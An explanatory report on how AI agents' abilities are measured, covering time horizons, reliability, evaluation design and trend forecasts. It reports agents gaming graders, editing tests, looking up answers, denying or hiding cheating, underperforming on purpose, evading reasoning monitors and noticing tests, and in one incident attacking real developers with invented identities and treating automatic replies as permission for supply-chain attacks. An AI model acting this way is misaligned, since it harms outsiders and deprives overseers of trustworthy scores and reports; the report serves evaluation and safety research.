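An attacker who can retry needs only one success. With a 10% chance per attempt, 22 independent attempts would give a 90% chance of at least one. In a real network, a failure might alert the defenders and make later attempts less likely to succeed. Still, one success is enough to show that an ability exists. CAISI and AISI concluded from Kimi K3's single complete solution that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, according to NIST.

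A lack of successes is harder to interpret. A model with a 5% chance of success per run would fail all ten runs about 60% of the time. Ten failures are therefore weak evidence of safety if an attacker could make a hundred attempts.

A user who cannot check the work needs nearly every run to succeed. Rabanser and colleagues argue that a 90% success rate with unpredictable failures can be good enough for an assistant, but not for an agent that works unsupervised. A programmer who reviews an agent's code can catch its mistakes. An agent that issues 1,000 refunds a day without review would make ten errors daily even with a 99% success rate. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation in the customer-service tests, although serious violations of any kind were rare among the newest models.

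People could check agents' work less if agents could tell which of their answers were wrong. Recent models have become better at estimating how often they succeed overall. But if an agent reports 80% confidence after every task and is right 80% of the time, its reports don't help anyone find the tasks it got wrong. The Princeton researchers found that on customer service tasks, newer models were generally better at telling their successes from their failures. On GAIA, newer models had not clearly improved, and some of the most recent ones were worse.

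## When does a passed test not count as a success?

The program that scores an agent test usually checks only the final answer. In the rainfall task described earlier, it would award a point for 14 October whether the agent converted the inches, found the date on the weather service's website or opened a file where the designer had left the answer by mistake. Only the first method shows that the agent can analyse the data, and someone has to read the transcript to tell which one the agent used. Transcripts also reveal the opposite error, when a capable agent fails because a tool broke or the model refused the task.

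### Looking up answers and fooling the grader

In late 2025, CAISI used an AI tool built by its staff to search its old transcripts for cheating, and people then checked each apparent success. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* divides the cases into two types. In solution contamination, the agent finds information that reveals the answer. In grader gaming, it satisfies the scoring program without doing the task as intended.

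| Test | What the agents did | Share of all runs | Models and number of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security) | Found the flag or a walkthrough online | 0.3% | GPT-5 (3), o3 (1) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | Read a newer version of the code in which someone had already fixed the fault | 0.1% | o3 (2) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | Changed the code so that it passed the checks without a real repair | 0.2% | o4-mini (5) |
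| CVE-Bench (security, CAISI's own version) | Caused the required effect without using the intended flaw | 4.8% | Claude Opus 4, o3, o4-mini, o1, GPT-4o |

These shares average over all the models, so they can hide a larger effect on one of them. All five cases of passing the software checks without a repair came from o4-mini. They make up 0.2% of the runs by five models, but 1% of o4-mini's 498 runs.

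The two types also affect comparisons between models differently. On Cybench, only o3 and GPT-5 solved tasks by searching the web. They were among the most capable agents in the review, so counting those solutions would exaggerate their lead over weaker models. On CVE-Bench, several models found the same loopholes in particular tasks, including GPT-4o, one of the weakest. A loophole that any model can use makes strong and weak models look more alike.

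Attempts to cheat were far more common than successes. CAISI found that all 14 models in its Cybench data tried to guess a flag at least once, some in most of their runs, and none guessed correctly. Agents also edited the tests that would judge their code, but this had no effect because the scoring system restores the original tests first. The testers were partly to blame. CAISI had left one Cybench answer in a configuration file that agents could open, and it had given agents internet access on SWE-bench so they could install the software they needed.

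Hamin and Edelman recommend that evaluators review transcripts, close loopholes in their tasks and state the rules clearly in the prompt. They also want evaluators to agree on what an agent may use in each benchmark. If one institute allows web searches and another forbids them, their scores on the same tasks measure different things.

### How often agents try

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, counts all attempts to cheat, including those that failed. AISI defines cheating as an action outside a task's scope, or against its rules, that an agent takes as a shortcut to the goal, whether or not it intends to deceive anyone. CAISI's narrower definition covers only solutions that make the measurement invalid, so the two institutes' cheating rates are not comparable.

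AISI examined 475 runs by each of five models on its cyber tasks, which require agents to break into simulated systems within set limits. No prompt encouraged cheating, but every model attempted it, in between 7.8% and 14.1% of its runs. Agents searched the internet for solutions, attacked a computer that was not the target, or probed the testing software for the answer, and they often tried more than one of these methods.

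More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less than others. AISI concludes that a model's training strongly influences how much it cheats, though five models are too few to rule out a weak link between capability and cheating.

An AI monitor labelled the runs, and AISI refined it several times to reduce false alarms. The monitor may still miss some cases, so AISI treats the detected rates as minimums. For example, if the monitor caught four out of five attempts, a detected rate of 14.1% would mean a true rate of about 17.6%.

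Asking an agent whether it cheated is a poor substitute for monitoring it. When AISI asked models whether they had done anything suspicious, they did not consistently mention the cheating. They described it as wrong in fewer than half of the cases, and often said it was allowed. In some cases the models may have misunderstood the rules. If so, clearer prompts would partly fix the problem.

The models' written reasoning was not reliable evidence either, because they often cheated without reasoning about it in writing. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides how much reasoning to write at each step, rarely wrote any for the action that counted as cheating. In other runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and took it anyway.

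### Three time horizons for one model

When cheating is common on the longest tasks, how testers count it can affect the result more than any other factor. Suppose an agent makes ten runs at eight-hour tasks. It succeeds legitimately in four, fails in two and cheats to get the answer in the other four. Its success rate is 40% if testers count the cheating runs as failures, 67% if they discard them and 80% if they count them as successes. On a logistic curve with a slope of 1, these rates correspond to 50% time horizons of about 5, 16 and 32 hours.

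METR faced this choice in June 2026 with GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its usual scaffold. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the tests it would have to pass.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Imaginary agent | GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% interval for GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 5 hours | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
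| Discard | 16 hours | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | 32 hours | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of about 4.6 doublings. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's earlier data, and at that rate the difference would be about 19 months of progress.

Each way of handling these runs assumes something about how the model would have performed if it had kept to the rules. Counting them as failures assumes that it would never have solved those tasks honestly, although an agent may cheat on a task it could have solved. Counting them as successes assumes that it would always have solved them. Discarding them assumes that the tasks on which the model cheated were no harder for it than the rest. It also left METR with no data on several long tasks, which is why the interval runs to 11,400 hours.

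METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measure of the model's ability. It judged from the long-term trend and other scores OpenAI supplied that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. The lowest figure is still useful to someone who needs the work done within the rules, because for that person a cheating run is a failure even if the model could have completed the task without cheating.

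METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, since this suggests that OpenAI's monitoring would also reveal more dangerous tendencies. By the same reasoning, a later model with less visible cheating might worry METR more, because it could have learned to avoid detection rather than become more honest. OpenAI had reported incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misconduct.

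### How far can AISI vouch for its own results?

AISI says that its staff manually review transcripts for all its published capability evaluations and that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated the results. If reviewers find cheating in a run, that run does not count towards the model's score.

The claim depends on what reviewers can notice. AISI says it can often detect cheating today by combining manual review with tools such as its monitor, but it expects these methods to become less effective as models improve. It also warns that pressure to publish quickly could leave evaluators too little time for checks. Manual review also doesn't always mean that someone reads every page, as AISI's 2024 software tests showed.

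Reading a model's reasoning may also become less informative. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that models of this class could evade the monitors that read their reasoning. OpenAI found this mainly by instructing the model to evade them, so the finding is little evidence of how often the model would do so unprompted.

A few undetected cases of cheating would barely change most of AISI's averages. If a model attempted to cheat in 14% of runs, and one attempt in ten succeeded without anyone noticing, its average success rate would be at most 1.4 percentage points too high. The risk is greater for time horizons, because AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more. Undetected cheating on two of these could noticeably lengthen a model's estimated horizon.

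### When a score is too low

Transcripts can also show that an agent is more capable than its score suggests. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* describes the review, mentioned earlier, of 6,390 transcripts of nine models making ten attempts at each of 71 security tasks. One agent refused to comply in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's misuse detector in 30%.

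Refusals like these can greatly reduce a time horizon at 80% success. If a filter blocks 30% of runs regardless of the task's length, the agent can succeed in at most 70% of runs, so it has no 80% horizon. A 10% refusal rate shortens the horizon, because the agent must succeed in 89% of the runs it doesn't refuse to reach 80% overall. If its success rate follows a logistic curve with a slope of 1, this halves the horizon.

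Several agents also gave up easily on difficult tasks. In about 30% of their messages, they said the task could not be solved with the information provided. Two agents called a tool in fewer than half of their turns, although their instructions told them to do so every time. These agents might score higher with a different prompt or scaffold, which an average success rate does not show. Faults in the tests can also lower scores.

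A faulty test can even lead an agent to cheat. In one of AISI's cyber tests, a configuration error made the task impossible. The agent kept trying and eventually set off a security alert by running code on an outside service in an attempt to reach AISI's testing systems. A less persistent agent would have stopped, and its failure would have looked like a lack of skill. Persistence helps agents finish long tasks, but it can also lead them to look for ways around the rules when a task is impossible.

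A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. UK AISI reported in December 2025 that models can do this when told to, but that it had found no evidence of them doing it spontaneously. Sandbagging is hard to rule out because a model that fails on purpose can produce the same transcript as one that lacks the skill. AISI compared ten detection methods in an auditing game, where investigators try to identify which models are hiding their abilities.

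### Ten runs that reached real people

An agent that reaches its goal can still be unreliable if it harms someone on the way. Most success rates don't account for such harm. One example is an incident during AISI's tests in late July 2026, which AISI disclosed in August.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs by seven models on two cyber ranges, with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters switched off. In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the simulated network and took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several online identities to pressure the volunteer maintainer, who refused the code. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

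Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in 1 of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took none in their 44 runs combined.

The 21% is not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 behaves this way. The runs influenced one another because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found them and reused its accounts. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to a sustained effort by one agent. It can't say how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere, or when the agents understood that their targets were real.

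AISI's setup contributed to the agents' behaviour. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the range without leaving the intended scope, but agents in other runs behaved the same way with correct instructions. AISI had not told the agents not to use the internet against outsiders, because it did not think models trained to behave well needed such a rule. It had deliberately given them internet access, so they did not break out of their sandbox.

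The first of these actions took place on 25 July. AISI discovered them on 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving the system, and staff stopped the runs within an hour. No one had been monitoring the agents in real time, so reviewing transcripts afterwards could keep a score accurate but could not protect people outside the test. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI also scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour it might have missed.

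The day after AISI's discovery, the security company Irregular told OpenAI of an incident involving OpenAI's models in Irregular's own security tests.

### Repeating the incident in a simulation

In September 2026, AISI tested whether newer models would do the same in a simulation with no connection to real systems. It looked for supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people later install. GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI had switched off the filters that normally block this activity.

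GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. It received an automatic reply saying to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Asking permission is therefore a weak safeguard if nobody is there to answer.

Clear rules made unsanctioned conduct much rarer. In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Gooding gives another set of AISI's figures from before the model's release. Unsanctioned conduct occurred in 60 of 499 runs (12%), but in only 2 of 500 (0.4%) when the instructions explicitly banned use of the internet. A company that ran such an agent a thousand times with the same ban could still expect about four violations if its work resembled the simulation.

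OpenAI's own test ranked the models in the opposite order. It measured how often a model facing a difficult or impossible task went beyond its authorised target. OpenAI based the test on an earlier incident in which its agents had broken out of a security evaluation and into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its target 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. Both results can be correct, because the two tests put the models in different situations and a model can learn to avoid one kind of violation but still commit another. A few days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

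According to AISI, the main weakness of its simulations is that a model may notice it is in one and behave differently. In an earlier exercise, an agent inside AISI's sandbox identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was, despite AISI's initial countermeasures. A model might behave better because it suspects a test, or worse because it believes nobody can get hurt. AISI says only that GPT-6 Astra could possibly attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation.

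### Comparing results before and after the incident

After the July incident, AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most testing around the start of October, after tightening control of internet access, introducing live monitoring of runs, and reviewing the design of its tests. AISI had also promised more checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route. Mathur reports that AISI kept the internet off for all the December tests on Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range.

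Most of these changes should lower an agent's score. Without the internet, the agent loses resources that real attackers have. It also can't look up the answer, which would have inflated any earlier scores where such searches went undetected. Live monitoring may stop some runs that would have reached the goal by a forbidden route. Repairing impossible tasks should raise the score, because agents can then solve tasks they would previously have failed.

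If a new model scores higher than an old one on the same correctly built tasks, without the internet access the old one had, the improvement is probably real and may be larger than it looks. If the score stays flat or falls slightly, the result is ambiguous, because the stricter conditions could have cancelled out a gain in ability. The break in AISI's data should mainly affect the cyber ranges, since AISI says it already used detailed network controls in its other evaluations.

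The best way to connect the two periods is to rerun older models under the new conditions. AISI partly did this on Zero Energy, where the older GPT-5.6 Sol worked without the internet, as the two Astra models did. AISI has no such link between Zero Energy and the spring results on The Last Ones, the simulated company network. To make one, it would have to rerun Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5 on that network with the internet off.

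## Do the results carry over to real work?

Even when an agent doesn't cheat, its score comes from an artificial task. Testers call the question of whether results also hold in real conditions "external validity", according to NAAIMES's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the international network of government institutes. Internal OpenAI records give reason to doubt that test results do hold. In October 2026 the company's agents finished fewer than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, although the best horizons measured in tests had reached about a working week.

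### How a test differs from a job

A test task usually has a clear goal. The agent in the rainfall task described earlier had to find one date. A farmer might instead ask whether last year was unusually wet, and the agent would have to decide which years to compare and what counts as unusual. Tests that leave out such decisions make agents look better than they would be in real use. METR tried to include more such decisions in its November 2026 update. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

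Automatic scoring mostly makes agents look better too. A program can check that software gives the right output, but a colleague also has to read the code, maintain it and fit it into a larger system. When METR scored agents' work as a whole instead of by algorithm, the agents' scores dropped substantially. Automatic scoring sometimes makes agents look worse, as when AISI's agents solved a security task but submitted the answer in the wrong format. NAAIMES warns that automating scoring pushes testers towards abilities that a machine can easily score. It advises them to check automatic scores against human judgements on a representative sample.

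Test tasks need little background, so that a skilled stranger can attempt them. An experienced employee already knows the employer's systems and habits, which is why METR's own staff fixed faults 5 to 18 times faster than outside contractors. Test times based on newcomers therefore overstate how well agents compare with experienced staff, though not with new recruits. But tests can understate an agent's ability if the employer would give it manuals, records of past repairs and internal tools that the test leaves out.

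Few test tasks involve other people. At work, an agent may have to get permission, wait for a reply or reconcile two managers' conflicting requests, so a test without these obstacles overstates how well it would do there. But colleagues also help, so a test that allows no help understates what a person and an agent can do together. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports OpenAI figures from September 2026 showing that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

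Mistakes in a sandbox cost nothing. Suppose a finished job is worth £100 to a company and its agent succeeds nine times in ten. If each failure costs £20 to put right, the company gains £88 per job on average. If each failure costs £2,000, it loses an average of £110 per job. Success rates don't include the cost of failure, so they overstate an agent's value where errors are expensive. They can also make a careful agent look worse, because stopping to check before an irreversible step uses tokens and earns no points.

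Most of these differences make agents look better, but small token budgets and simple scaffolds lower their scores. The overall error varies from job to job.

### The International AI Safety Report

The second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026 and chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks of about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. *AI Safety* (2026), a blog post that reproduces part of the report's summary, adds that performance remained "jagged", with leading systems still failing at some seemingly simple tasks.

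According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report found that models become less reliable when a project has many steps. Agents had completed a variety of software tasks with little oversight, but could not yet handle the range of complex tasks and long-term planning needed to fully automate many jobs.

*A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a post on the OECD's AI website, draws on the report to argue that current tests fall short, and describes growing agreement on this among experts and governments. Another obstacle is that some models can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, as AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* notes.

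The half-hour figure was soon out of date. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview, released that spring, at four hours. The conclusion about jobs has held up better, because most jobs include deciding what to do, dealing with people and judging whether the result is good enough, and a longer horizon on self-contained tasks doesn't show that an agent can do these things.

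### The joint tests of July 2025

The international network has studied how much the results of agent tests depend on the testers' methods. In its third joint exercise, in July 2025, participants from Europe, Asia, Africa, Australia and Canada tested models labelled only A to F. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes two strands, a Singapore-led one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and a UK-led one on cyber security.

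The Singapore strand tested Models A and B on about 1,500 tasks in nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. An agent passed a task if it behaved safely. The highest pass rate in any language was about 57% for Model A and 35% for Model B. An earlier exercise with conversational tasks produced rates of up to about 99%. The two exercises used different models and topics, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that a model that behaves safely in conversation may not do so as an agent. Safeguards were slightly stronger in English overall, but not for every model and type of risk.

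Models C and D judged the agents' behaviour and disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases respectively. In most languages they were more lenient than the reviewers because they missed nuances and inconsistencies, so a test that relied on such a judge would make agents look safer than they are.

In the cyber strand, institutes gave Models E and F ten attempts at each task in two public benchmarks, then varied the settings. UK AISI notes that earlier exercises showed that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes". The 2025 results were more mixed. Removing a single tool, changing a prompt or raising the token limit made little difference. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, lowered Model F's accuracy but hardly affected Model E. Even if a tester used the same temperature for both models, the choice of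 temperature could therefore change the measured gap between them.

The institutes also found that the agents had run into bugs in the virtual machines used for testing on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. The agents could still have solved these tasks another way, but the bugs may have lowered their scores. The exercise covered only two models and a few variations, which is too few to show which settings matter in general.

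### What the institutes agree on

The network's members met in San Diego in December 2025 to look for common ground. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from February 2026, lists eight areas of agreement. Testers should decide a test's purpose in advance, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, and check the results for faults, for example by reading transcripts. They should report each test separately and make the main findings easy to understand. The other three areas bear directly on real use. Testers should estimate performance realistically, match scaffolds and spending to actual use, and consider different languages and cultures. NIST called this consensus preliminary.

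Members had not settled how to test a whole AI system, including its tools and surroundings, rather than the model alone. They also had not decided whether every test needs a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm, what to prioritise when resources are short, how much to publish, or how flexible report templates should be.

UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) records that three institutes had published answers to some of these questions by July 2026. Singapore's institute recommends testing whole systems in realistic environments and measuring both their results and how they reach them. Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible, except about details that would help someone misuse a model or let developers train on the test. France's institute advises testers to first identify the decision their results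 will inform, and to start with quick tests that show whether a closer look is worthwhile.

The network also finished its first best-practice guide that month, which does not cover agent tests. NAAIMES says many of the guide's recommendations also apply to agents, but that scaffolds, sandboxes and reliability raise further problems. It refers readers to other work on these problems, including the Princeton reliability study discussed earlier. The network plans to pay particular attention to agents in its next guidance, but it has no common standard for testing them yet.

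### What people use agents for

Tests are more informative if they resemble the work people give to agents. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined 177,436 publicly available tools for agents, created between November 2024 and February 2026. The tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software. According to UK AISI's summary of the study, *How are AI Agents used?*, tools for software development and IT made up 67% of the total and 90% of downloads. The emphasis on technical tasks in AISI's and METR's tests therefore matches much of current use, although a download doesn't show that an agent used the tool successfully.

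Test conditions match real work less well. Tools that let agents act on other systems, instead of only reading or analysing information, grew from 24% to 65% of monthly downloads in 16 months. General-purpose tools for uncontrolled settings such as the open web grew from 41% to 50%. The number of MCP servers (packages of tools) that can make payments rose from 46 in January 2025 to over 1,200 a year later. Many handle cryptocurrency, and those payments may be irreversible. More agents can therefore make costly mistakes, and ordinary success rates don't measure those costs.

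UK AISI has also measured how much AI helps people with common types of work. In a pilot study for *AI and the future of work*, it gave four tasks to 500 people and let a randomly chosen group use a leading language model from early 2025. On average, people with AI scored 25% higher and earned 61% more points per minute. AI improved quality by 22% on a monitoring task and 23% on a technical drafting task, but did not save time on either. On a task that involved explaining information to others, it cut the time by 42% without improving quality.

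The fourth task asked for an open-ended strategic plan, and using AI produced no statistically significant gain on any measure. This fits METR's finding that models are weaker at work that calls for judgement. But AISI cautions that its sample was small, and human and automatic graders agreed least on this task, so the study could have missed a real benefit. The study also tested people using a language model, not agents working alone. AISI plans to test agents on these tasks next, with minimal human input.

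### Why success at work falls short of test horizons

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of its researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks without human help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that some of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate.

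These rates are much lower than METR's tests would suggest. If GPT-6 Astra has a 50% horizon of 40 hours (the working week that Faisal reports) and a slope of 0.6 (as for Claude Opus 4.6), the logistic curve predicts 83% success on a three-hour task. Fitting the same kind of curve to OpenAI's two October figures, with every task in the shorter band counted as 2.8 hours and every task in the longer band as 5.7 hours, gives a 50% horizon of only about 2.2 hours. That is roughly one-eighteenth of the horizon in METR's tests.

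Differences in how METR and OpenAI measure human time could explain much of this gap. METR's times describe skilled newcomers, while OpenAI's time bands rest on estimates of human effort, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) points out. If those estimates describe researchers who already know the company's systems, newcomers would need longer for the same tasks. The table shows the effect on a three-hour task, using the range that METR found when it compared contractors with its own staff:

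| Newcomer's time compared with an insider's | Length of the task for a newcomer | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 3 hours | 83% |
| 5 times as long | 15 hours | 64% |
| 18 times as long | 54 hours | 46% |

The last row matches OpenAI's figure exactly, but this is partly luck, because the multiples come from repairs to METR's own software and the difference at OpenAI may be larger or smaller. Still, the table shows that a time horizon of a working week and a 46% success rate on three-hour tasks can both be correct.

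OpenAI's measure is also stricter in some ways. A run that needs human help does not count as unaided success, and researchers sometimes give agents vague or impossible tasks. Seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take a person a long time to fix, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

Success also depends heavily on the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. The rate for monitoring may be high because a person can spend hours watching a training run without doing anything difficult.

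Naam makes a similar comparison at 80% success and finds horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already accounts for vague or unsolvable tasks and faulty tools. His estimates from a general index of AI ability are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively, so he concludes that the well-known charts of AI progress give a wrong picture of real work.

Naam accepts that an expert may be up to ten times faster than the people who set METR's task times. That would leave only a three- to fourfold gap, which stricter judgements of success might explain. The size of the gap is uncertain, because the longer horizons are extrapolations and 80% horizons depend strongly on the choice of curve.

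Agents can be useful even when their rate of unaided success is low. In an internal OpenAI poll reported by Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic staff told METR that research there advances mainly with AI assistance rather than through fully autonomous work. METR nevertheless attributed around 80% of the company's recent speed-up, described earlier, to its use of AI. That share is very uncertain, and the measure of the speed-up may exaggerate real progress because it relies on tasks that are easy to check.

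## How far ahead can the trend be read?

Today's time horizon and its doubling time are enough to calculate a horizon for next year, but UK AISI warns against using its results this way. In December 2025, it wrote that its *Frontier AI Trends Report* "should not be read as a forecast", and in May 2026 it called the exponential curve behind its doubling times an imperfect model, neither a prediction nor a fixed law. The caution is justified, because modest changes in the assumptions can change the projected horizon a lot, even 18 months ahead. So far, though, expectations have mostly been too low.

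### What an extrapolation assumes

People extrapolate anyway because they have to plan. A department designing a two-year security programme must assume something about the agents of 2028. Assuming they will be no better than today's is also a forecast, and one that would have been wrong every year since 2023. AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, from October 2025, used METR's seven-month doubling time for software rather than a trend of AISI's own, and projected that agents would complete month-long tasks with 50% success by 2030.

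A projection like this works only if the growth rate stays constant, and the rate changed when reasoning models arrived in late 2024. The tasks must also stay representative of the work in question. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for the OECD, lists METR's doubling times for several fields. They range from 2.5 months for science questions to 20 months for self-driving cars, with software at seven months. Because the rates differ this much, a trend in cyber tasks is a poor guide to other work.

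Finally, the test must include tasks long enough to measure the next model. AISI's longest cyber task takes an expert 12 hours, so its suite could not confirm a horizon of 28 hours, let alone 200. Adding longer tasks is slow, because timing one expert on a 200-hour task would take five working weeks.

### One projection, several answers

The calculation itself is short:

future horizon = present horizon × 2^(months ahead / doubling time)

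In spring 2026, the best models' 80% horizon on AISI's cyber tasks was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. To illustrate the trend rather than predict it, the table extends both figures at AISI's two published doubling times.

| Starting horizon | Doubling time | After 6 months | After 18 months | After 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 8 months | 3.4 hours | 9.5 hours | 45 hours |
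| 2 hours | 4.7 months | 4.8 hours | 28 hours | 400 hours |
| 14 hours | 8 months | 24 hours | 67 hours | 320 hours |
| 14 hours | 4.7 months | 34 hours | 200 hours | 2,800 hours |

The choice between AISI's two doubling times changes the projection by a factor of only 1.4 after six months, but by a factor of 3 after 18 months and 9 after three years. The choice of token budget makes a sevenfold difference from the start, so it matters more than the doubling time for at least the first two years.

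Even the 4.7-month doubling time is uncertain, and AISI's range of 4.1 to 5.0 months would change the 28-hour projection to between 24 and 42 hours. The 200-hour figure is the least reliable of the 18-month projections because it starts from a horizon longer than any task in the suite and applies a growth rate that AISI measured at the smaller budget. Progress in the year to July 2026 was faster at the larger budget.

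### How past expectations turned out

The eight-month doubling time dates from November 2025. AISI revised it to 4.7 months in February, and by May two models had exceeded that trend too. AISI had called eight months an upper bound, which allowed for faster growth, but anyone who planned around that figure would have been far off within six months.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. It was not the leading model in security, so a rough calculation can take the best horizon at the time to be twice as long, 32 minutes. Seven months later, that horizon would have grown to 59 minutes if it doubled every eight months, or 90 minutes if it doubled every 4.7 months. AISI's estimate for the best models was about two hours, longer than either projection.

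AISI also underestimated how well models would do on Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range. According to Engadget, AISI spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, but two did.

This miss is less clear-cut than it looks, because the misconfigured network gave the agents an easier start than AISI intended. AISI presumably made its prediction about the network as designed, and nobody knows whether that version would have withstood the agents until the end of the year.

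Two cases are too few to show that forecasts tend to be too low. If forecasts were equally likely to be too high or too low, two would both be too low a quarter of the time. But there is other evidence of this tendency. *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, an article on the Romanian news site cursdeguvernare.ro, reports that AISI said cyber progress in 2026 was faster than it had forecast, even though it kept raising its forecasts throughout the year.

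The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 projected that agents could complete software tasks of several hours by 2027 if the length of those tasks kept doubling every seven months, according to the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*. Claude Mythos Preview reached that level in April 2026, with METR horizons of at least 16 hours at 50% success and about four hours at 80%.

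These misses all concern the same year and a handful of models, so they are not independent. They may also be a biased sample, because people are less likely to write about a test that lasts as long as its designers expected.

A curve fitted to several years of data includes the older, slower growth, so its forecasts are too low while progress is speeding up. If progress slowed, the same method would give forecasts that were too high. The low forecasts so far are therefore good evidence that growth sped up, but they don't justify raising every future forecast.

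### Why growth could slow

The most developed argument for a slowdown concerns computing power. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from the fact that METR's time horizon and the computing used to develop AI both grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025. In their model, a longer horizon comes from more training compute or better algorithms, and better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute. It follows that

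growth rate of horizon = constant × growth rate of compute

If compute grew half as fast, a doubling time of seven months would become 14.

To test part of the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared large and small versions of two open-weight model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Training methods were nearly the same within each family, so the main difference was compute. On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose with compute in a roughly straight line over about four orders of magnitude, with some flattening at the top. The flattening shrank when they adjusted for how efficiently each model had used its compute. They do not consider this result decisive, because it covers only two families and shows signs of flattening.

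They then applied the model to OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Agents would complete one-month tasks with 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the delay would be seven years. The delay is longer at 80% because agents reach that milestone later, so more of the growth towards it happens after the slowdown.

A slowdown in 2028 would hardly affect milestones that agents reach before then. Faisal reported that by September 2026, GPT-6 Astra could finish software tasks that take a person a working week. If so, tasks that take a working month are about two doublings away. At seven months per doubling, agents would reach them in late 2027.

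Rising costs could slow compute growth sooner. The computing cost of training a leading model rose 2.8-fold a year between 2015 and 2024, according to Hobbs and colleagues. If the scale of training keeps growing at its recent pace, the largest training run in 2030 could need about 6 gigawatts of power. At the time of that estimate, all the data centres in the United States together were using about 20 gigawatts.

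The OECD paper also suggests that part of the recent speed-up may have been temporary. Developers had been increasing the compute used for reasoning training about tenfold a year. That could continue only until reasoning training took up most of the available training compute, perhaps in 2026, after which its growth would slow to about fourfold a year. AISI's 4.7-month estimate starts with the first reasoning models, so it may include a burst of growth that cannot be repeated. METR's results up to November 2026 show no slowdown, since Faisal puts the latest doubling time at about 3.6 months.

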